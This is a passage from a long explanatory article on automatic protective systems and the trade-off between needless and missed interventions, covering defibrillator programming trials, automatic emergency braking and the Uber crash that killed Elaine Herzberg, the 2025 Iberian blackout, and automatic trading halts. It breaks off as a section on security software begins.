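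One American College of Cardiology summary of the trial calls the results "hypothesis generating", while another, *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming*, recommends that doctors adopt the new settings "as soon as possible". That recommendation is easier to defend than the claim that the settings reduced deaths. Even if they saved no lives, they spared about one patient in six an inappropriate treatment, with no clear sign of harm.

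### Later trials and current settings

MADIT-RIT excluded people who had already had a dangerous ventricular rhythm and so were more likely to have another. ADVANCE III, a trial of 1,902 patients, included some people with that history. Its standard devices detected an episode when 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats were too short, and the others waited for 30 of 40. At 190 beats a minute, the twelve extra beats take about four seconds. De Sensi and colleagues report that this wait reduced treatments by 37%, with no significant increase in fainting or deaths.

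Leong and colleagues cite meta-analyses of the randomised trials, which found fewer deaths and no extra fainting with longer detection. These analyses probably include MADIT-RIT, so they are not fully independent support for its results. Some doctors have gone further and set a single limit of 220 beats a minute. In a registry of more than 500 patients with this setting, described in *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, 1.9% had symptoms from slower ventricular rhythms that the device left untreated, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the settings.

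Four heart-rhythm societies recommended longer waits and higher limits in 2015. Some patients with devices set this way later came to harm, and Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the settings for each manufacturer's devices to reduce that risk in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. They still held that randomised trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. Their reason applies to many automatic systems. A patient who avoids a needless shock never finds out, but a device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm leaves a detailed record. Adjusting the settings after each recorded failure would therefore gradually bring back the needless treatments.

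*Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guidance worked at one Japanese hospital. The hospital's new standard settings treat rhythms from about 188 beats a minute as possible fibrillation, require 30 fast intervals out of 40, and try pacing first. In two matched groups of 63 patients, 7 patients with the new settings had any treatment, compared with 21 with other settings. But inappropriate treatments did not fall, and the patients with the new settings may have had better drugs. One device failed to treat a tachycardia that stayed below its rate limit after the patient started a drug for abnormal rhythms. Doctors may therefore need to change the rate limit when they change a patient's drugs.

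### Machine learning

Researchers are also trying to identify rhythms more accurately. *Explainable Parallel CNN-LSTM Model for Differentiating Ventricular Tachycardia from Supraventricular Tachycardia* (2025) presents a neural network for one of the hardest distinctions, telling ventricular tachycardia from a supraventricular rhythm that looks like it. The network is meant to assist cardiologists and uses a standard 12-lead hospital recording, whereas an ICD has only the signals from its own electrodes. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (van Krimpen, John and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from implanted devices, but its network classifies fast rhythms in the upper chambers for remote monitoring and doesn't decide whether to give a shock.

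*Application of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Arrhythmia Detection* cites a network that classified recordings from implanted devices with 95.2% accuracy. The number of needless shocks it would prevent also depends on how common each rhythm is. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes the risk of *shortcut learning*. If most of the training examples of a rhythm have a similar heart rate, the network may learn the rate instead of the rhythm, and an ICD using it would again be judging rhythms by their speed.

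Even a perfect rhythm classifier would have treated many tachycardias in MADIT-RIT that didn't need treatment. To predict which tachycardias need treatment, a network would have to learn from episodes whose natural course is known, and a device that treats immediately interrupts that course. Devices programmed to wait could provide some such examples, but only at heart rates where doctors consider waiting safe.

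## Automatic braking: needless stops and missed ones

A defibrillator can often wait for a fast rhythm to stop by itself, but a car that waits gets closer to the obstacle. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. It cuts a car's rear-end crashes by about half, but it sometimes brakes hard when there is nothing in the way. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking in case of a false alarm.

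### How a car comes to brake by itself

Cameras, usually combined with radar, measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the *time to collision*. A car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) towards a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead has two seconds. The software also has to predict whether the object will be in the car's path, because most objects ahead of a car never will be. On a bend, for example, a parked car may be straight ahead for a moment even though the road curves away from it. Most systems first warn the driver and then brake if the driver doesn't respond.

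A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so to avoid hitting a stationary object it must start braking when the time to collision is at least *v*/(2*a*). With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, this minimum time is about 1.25 seconds at 45 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph, plus the time the brakes take to respond.

The time needed to swerve around an object, perhaps a second, hardly changes with speed, but the time needed to brake increases. At 62 mph, the system may therefore have to brake while an alert driver could still steer clear. Waiting would show whether the driver steers, but braking later means a harder impact if the driver doesn't.

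Needless braking is dangerous mainly because drivers behind have no reason to expect a stop. If two cars brake equally hard to a standstill, the second avoids the first only if its driver reacts in less than the time gap between them. For example, a driver who follows one second behind and takes a second and a half to react will hit the car in front.

Suppose, for illustration, that one needless emergency stop in 50 causes a crash as bad as the one that correct braking would prevent. The car should then brake on fairly weak evidence, whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold should be higher when a heavy truck is close behind and near zero when the road is empty. Needless stops can also lead drivers to switch the system off, which removes its protection in real emergencies.

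### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 45 mph when Herzberg, who was 49, walked across the road in front of it, pushing a bicycle. There was no crosswalk, but there were street lights. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

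| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
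| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | suppression ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software didn't predict that she would cross its path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the lane. The software also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it consistently classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing like this.

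With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software withheld emergency braking for one second, a delay called *action suppression*, so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

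After that second, the car braked hard only if doing so could avoid the crash without exceeding the same limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

These rules filtered out real emergencies as well as false ones. An emergency by definition needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be even closer, so it would need to brake even harder. Unless the other road user moved out of the way or the software changed its prediction, the car would never brake hard. By contrast, the defibrillators in MADIT-RIT had the shortest waits for the most dangerous rhythms.

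By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, removing the one-second delay alone would probably have done little, but removing it along with Uber's braking limits might have saved Herzberg's life. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from her. Immediate braking at 0.71 g would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, but Uber's separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept it at 30 mph or more. The police measured the car's full braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, which could just have stopped the car in time if the brakes had responded instantly.

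The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining suppression with a rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the operator as the main protection.

### The two backups

The Volvo came with its own AEB, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

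Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its AEB braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of them, partly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

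The human backup failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and once kept her eyes off the road for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

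The system did not alert the operator when it began suppressing the brakes for one second. Uber expected her to recognise the hazard herself during that second, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

Uber had also weakened this backup. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet simplified logging events. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a person who watches a system work correctly that often is likely to stop watching closely.

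Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with two operators per car and a system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, no longer suppressed braking, and would brake to soften a crash. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's AEB could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

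Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where there was less to confuse the software and more time to check a detection. The result shows that Uber could have fixed the radar conflict and the lost tracking history without accepting more false braking, but not that the car didn't need the delay at 45 mph in Tempe.

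### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest study of AEB comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government run by the non-profit MITRE. PARTS matched police crash reports with manufacturers' records of which cars had AEB. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a data set of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. WardsAuto reports that the analysis used about 2.1 million of those crashes.

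Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another. MITRE (2025) reports that the reduction grew from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023. The figure includes crashes of all severities. (PARTS looked at injuries separately in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published that November.)

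The benefit was much smaller for people outside cars. Cars with pedestrian AEB had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. A pedestrian is harder to detect than the back of a car, especially at night, and can step into the road with little warning. Pedestrians make up 18% of US traffic deaths, so these missed stops remain a large problem.

The study compares cars with and without AEB, and the researchers have left to later work the question of whether the system activated in a given crash. The rear-end result also provides little evidence about false positives, because a car that brakes for nothing is more likely to be hit from behind than to hit something, and AEB is not meant to prevent that kind of crash.

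### Complaints about braking for nothing

Evidence on needless braking comes mostly from drivers' complaints. In 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened investigations into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and in Honda's Accord and CR-V. In May 2023 it opened another into Freightliner trucks, after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of these trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. That investigation was still open in late November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. In an earlier consultation, truckers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a curve could set off the brakes.

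Complaint counts can reveal a defect, but they can't show how common it is. Many drivers who have one unexplained stop probably never report it, and others may report a correct stop because they didn't notice the hazard. Regulators would also need to know how far the vehicles had driven to tell whether eighteen complaints reflect a rare nuisance or a serious fault. As a result, there is no public estimate of the crashes AEB causes comparable to the PARTS estimate of the percentage it prevents.

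### The US standard for both errors

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks and sets minimum performance. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

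The standard also has two tests intended to limit false activations, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, which reflects radar strongly and is like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car should not brake significantly on its own in either test.

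These tests can reveal a system that brakes at every metal plate, but they can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. To be 95% confident that needless stops happen less than once in 100,000 miles, engineers would need about 300,000 miles of driving without one. A system could therefore pass every test and still brake too readily on real roads.

Carmakers fear that the standard will push them towards such systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the group considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its head, John Bozzella, said the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers. The group wants to avoid the cost,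 but its objection is plausible because at higher speeds the car has to start braking earlier, when the driver could still swerve.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency said that preliminary tests of 2025 models had found problems with consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

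Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reprinted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Some of that benefit may come without the standard, since the 20 manufacturers that made a voluntary pledge in 2016 had fitted some form of AEB to at least 95% of their new vehicles by the end of 2023. But the pledge doesn't guarantee that those systems can stop a car at 62 mph or detect someone crossing a dark road.

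The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, which includes a request for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. The manufacturers are probably best placed to supply those data, but they are also suing to overturn the rule.

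## Chain reactions: the Iberian blackout and automatic trading halts

A car that brakes for no reason mainly endangers the people in the vehicle behind it, but a power plant that disconnects itself from the grid changes the voltage at nearby plants, which may then disconnect too. On 28 April 2025, such a cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds. Financial markets are also prone to chain reactions, which exchanges try to stop by automatically pausing trading. A five-second pause seems to have worked in 2010, but more than a thousand pauses on one day in 2015 made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

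### Why power plants disconnect themselves

Too much voltage can break down insulation, overheat transformers and destroy the electronics in solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. Plants therefore have overvoltage protection, in which a relay or software in the inverter disconnects the plant if the voltage stays above a set limit for a set time. Engineers call this disconnection a *trip*. The protection is conventional engineering, not artificial intelligence, because it only compares a measurement with a fixed number.

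Tripping usually costs a plant's owner much less than damage would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless trip costs €10,000 in lost sales and that staying connected through a dangerous voltage costs €5 million in repairs. The owner's action threshold is then 0.2%, meaning that tripping is the less expensive choice on average whenever the probability of damage is higher than that.

But a trip also affects everyone else on the grid. If each trip, needed or not, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €1 billion blackout, its expected cost rises by €1 million. Counting that cost raises the threshold to about 20%. An owner who sets the relay only to protect the plant will therefore disconnect the plant in many situations where the country would be better off if it stayed connected.

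Grid rules are meant to correct this by requiring plants to stay connected through moderate disturbances. In North America, a standard reproduced in WECC's *Generator Frequency and Voltage Protective Relay Settings* requires owners to set their relays accordingly. In Spain, plants on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network had to tolerate up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

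### How one disconnection leads to the next

In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store a little energy and give it back many times a second. *Reactive power* measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains its effect on voltage. Equipment that behaves like a coil absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage nearby, while equipment that behaves like a capacitor produces it and raises the voltage. Generators and inverters can do either, depending on their controls. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so lowering a high voltage in southern Spain requires equipment located there.

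Power lines affect the voltage too. A line that carries a lot of power absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one may produce more than it absorbs. On 28 April these effects formed a loop:

1. A plant that had been absorbing reactive power tripped, so its absorption stopped.
2. The lines that had carried its output now carried less power, so they absorbed less as well.
3. The voltage rose for both reasons.
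4. The higher voltage tripped more plants and small rooftop inverters, and the loop began again.

Such a loop dies out if each loss triggers a smaller one. As an invented example, suppose every 100 megawatts (MW) that trips raises the voltage enough to trip another 50 MW. An initial loss of 300 MW then grows to a total of 600 MW and stops. If every 100 MW trips another 120 MW instead, each round is bigger than the last, and the losses continue until something stops them or no plants are left. The amount that each 100 MW trips in a real grid changes from minute to minute. It is higher when many plants have limits just above the current voltage, and lower when other equipment can quickly absorb more reactive power.

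Spain's wind and solar plants did not provide that quick absorption. They ran at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant cut its output by half, its absorption fell by half, even if the voltage was already too high.

### Ninety seconds on 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's 472-page report of 20 March 2026, gives the main sequence of events.

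In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage in the Spanish grid twice began to oscillate. Operators reconnected lines and cut exports to France, which stopped the oscillations but left each line carrying less power, so the voltage rose. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage too low at times. By 12:32 the grid looked normal again, with voltages below 420 kV.

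The table combines the panel's figures with more precise times from Bialek:

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output; smaller ones cut output or tripped; demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW | about 708 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz province tripped | 727 MW |
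| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces tripped | 928 MW |
| 12:33:18–12:33:21 | Voltage rose sharply in southern Spain, then in Portugal, and many more plants tripped | no separate total |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding started | |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco tripped | |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped | |
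| 12:33:24.0 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, tripped | |

Demand rose partly because rooftop solar systems tripped and the homes they supplied began drawing power from the grid instead. The panel found that this shifted power flows and left some transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

Nineteen seconds passed between the losses in Granada and Badajoz, and then about one second before the next group of plants tripped. Spanish operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

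The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal lost all the demand they were supplying, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. More than 50 million people lost electricity. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Plants that tripped too early

Some plants should have stayed connected. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the rules. Some relays had limits below the required level, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Others measured the voltage at a point far from where the plant joined the grid.

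Bialek writes that plants were tripping while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV. That seems right for the loss near Granada. But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report, gives a reading of 435.4 kV at 12:33:16, when the Badajoz plants began to trip. That is just above the 435 kV that every plant had to tolerate, so a plant under the older requirement, which stopped at that level, could have tripped without breaking the rule.

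Even a relay that tripped early may have been responding to a real overvoltage at its own location while the main grid was within limits. Many renewable plants connect to the 400 kV network through shared 220 kV substations. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American research institute EPRI, explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side pushed the voltage on the 220 kV side too high, and protection there disconnected the plants. The transformers can adjust the ratio between the two voltages, but too slowly to help within a few seconds.

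Later trips are easier to defend, because once the voltage had passed a plant's required limit, its owner was entitled to disconnect it to protect the equipment. But Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. This left little or no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect.

The panel could not tell which kind many of the trips were, and it could not establish the cause of most of the trips between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the plants' owners said they had no fault recordings. So nobody can say how much of the lost power came from badly set relays, or whether the cascade would have stopped if every plant had followed the rules.

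### Why load shedding didn't help

When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls below the normal 50 cycles a second. Automatic load shedding then disconnects some customers so that demand matches what the remaining plants can supply. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, load shedding detected a real fall in frequency and worked as designed.

But the overvoltage had caused the fall in frequency, and disconnecting customers made the overvoltage worse. Their motors had been absorbing reactive power, and without their demand the lines carried even less power. Load shedding may also cut off rooftop solar panels on the same circuits, which removes some of the generation it is meant to protect. Bialek reports that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, because too many plants had already tripped.

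### Several causes and a dispute about blame

The panel found no single cause. Its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and several weaknesses had reduced that capacity. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than they were supposed to, and the rules imposed no penalty for this. Only ten conventional plants were available to control voltage dynamically, because another had a fire and its replacement did not connect in time. The hand-operated reactors, the high voltage limit and the badly set relays added to the problem.

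The panel's main recommendations address these weaknesses. Renewable plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, absorbing more when it rises. Operators should automate shunt reactors, check the settings of overvoltage protection and keep Spain's 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. Small solar inverters should ride through brief spikes, and emergency plans should cover fast rises in voltage as well as falls in frequency. The panel cannot enforce these measures, but in October 2025 Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

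Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spanish generation that day, and most of the early losses came from them. But Portugal, which Bialek says faced similar conditions, required renewable plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and none of its plants tripped until the Spanish grid was already collapsing. The final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, says that even much higher *inertia*, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This counts against the common suggestion that Spain needed more heavy spinning generators to provide inertia, though conventional plants could have helped by absorbing more reactive power.

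The companies involved blame one another. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said that the generators whose loss set off the collapse had disconnected incorrectly, and that conventional plants had failed to absorb enough reactive power. According to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses*, the power companies reply that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems from earlier warnings. Two of those companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a review by EPRI that supports part of their case. It found that operators made over a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which can make it harder to keep track of the grid.

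Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. It said the alleged breaches did not by themselves show who had caused the blackout, according to El Español's *Competencia abre varios expedientes sancionadores por el apagón del 28-A* (2026). The CNMC also has a stake in the question, because a reform of the operating rules that Red Eléctrica had sent it in 2021 was still awaiting approval when the grid failed.

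By October the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). In early December it was preparing its first proposed fines, of up to €600,000 for minor breaches (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports only three cases in the "very serious" category, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola.

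### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Trading software can create a similar loop, with prices and trading volume in place of voltage. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, a fund manager began selling $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sales were investigated by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their staffs' executive summary, which explains how the selling led to more selling.

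The fund manager's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of that period.

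At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard that triggered the pause is designed to detect a chain reaction before it happens. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The exchange can see all these orders, so it can pause trading before they set one another off.

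When trading resumed after the pause, the price stabilised and then recovered. CFTC and SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. During the pause, pressure from other sellers eased and more buyers came forward. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so an end to its selling doesn't explain the recovery. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing and the return of buyers make that the most plausible explanation.

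Meanwhile, a different kind of pause was making things worse in the stock market. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for problems. This made sense for each firm, which might otherwise have traded on bad data. But these firms supplied many of the offers to buy, and when they stopped together, some shares traded for a cent. Like the Spanish power plants, each firm protected itself by withdrawing something the others needed.

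### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

After 2010, US regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares and funds. If a security's price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) calls 24 August 2015 the first real chance to assess the reforms that followed 2010. The paper came from BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and so had an interest in how the halts treated them. According to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, the E-Mini fell 5% before the market opened, the most it was allowed to, and the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell further.

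The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. If a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders can profit by buying the fund and selling the shares, which normally keeps the two prices close.

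To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. But other safeguards against a crash had kept nearly half of the shares in these baskets from trading at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange. Without reliable prices for the baskets, many traders had good reason to stay away, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The falls triggered trading halts, which stopped anyone from buying the underpriced funds.

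The affected products averaged just over three halts each, so a single five-minute pause often failed to restore a stable price. But the halts can't explain all of that morning's extreme price swings. A large fund that holds Nasdaq shares also had them, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Also, 80% of exchange-traded products were never halted.

InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that fund providers, traders and exchange officials broadly agreed afterwards that the halt rules should change, but did not agree on how. Fewer halts would let traders correct prices sooner, but would also let more investors sell at a bad price before it was corrected.

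In 2010, the exchange paused one market for everyone, just long enough for buyers to respond, while they could still see prices in other markets. In 2015, hundreds of related securities stopped and restarted at different times, and each halt removed a price that traders needed to value the others. A pause is more likely to help if it stops the whole feedback loop and leaves traders with the information they need to resume trading.

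A power grid has no equivalent of the five-second pause, because supply and demand must match at every moment. Engineers have to weaken the loop while the grid is running. A time delay on each relay lets a short voltage spike pass, at some risk to the equipment. Plants that absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises work even better, because they lower the voltage.

### Why testing each device misses the problem

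An engineer can test an overvoltage relay by feeding it a high voltage and checking that it trips at the right level and time. The test voltage stays the same whether or not the relay trips. On the Spanish grid, each trip raised the voltage that the remaining relays were measuring, so the cascade could have happened even if every relay had passed its test.

A chain reaction can happen when many devices respond to the same quantity and their responses push it further in the direction that triggers them. Unlike a common-cause failure that starts with one bad sensor, this can happen even when every sensor is right. If a second plant detects an overvoltage, that doesn't confirm that the first plant needed to trip, because the first trip may have caused the overvoltage.

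Identical settings make the problem worse, because one manufacturer's choice can affect many plants, much as a faulty security update can disable many computers at once. In a 2022 disturbance in Texas, several solar farms with inverters from the same manufacturer tripped on a protection that ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, found the inverters did not need. On 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia lost power when high voltage tripped every transformer between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks (ENTSO-E, 2026).

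Tests of the whole grid can miss the danger too. On the morning of 28 April, operators' calculations showed that the Spanish system could survive the loss of any one line, plant or other component. This standard safety test does not cover dozens of plants tripping in response to one another. A fuller simulation would need the real settings of all those plants and of many rooftop inverters, and grid operators did not have those settings. Bialek adds that engineers understand individual inverters well, but not yet how thousands of them behave together.

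The panel therefore wants operators to investigate unexpected trips in normal operation, which can reveal bad settings before they contribute to a cascade. EPRI says overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected Spanish generators and customers before the blackout, and describes these trips as symptoms of a wider problem with voltage control.

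## Computer security: isolating machines and accounts without asking

Security software that cuts off a computer gives up one machine to protect the others, whereas a power plant that trips protects itself and leaves the rest of the grid to cope. The main threat is *ransomware*, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. The organisation may lose most of its computers if the security software acts too late, but acting on a false detection can lock staff out of systems that were working properly. In spring 2026, a rule that Microsoft had written in response to a real attack removed legitimate security certificates from customers' computers.

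### How scattered alerts become one incident

Most suspicious events on an office network are harmless. Employees sometimes get odd emails, sign in from abroad or rename thousands of files at once. If all three happen on one employee's account within an hour, an attack is much more likely, so security software groups related alerts into an *incident* and scores them together.

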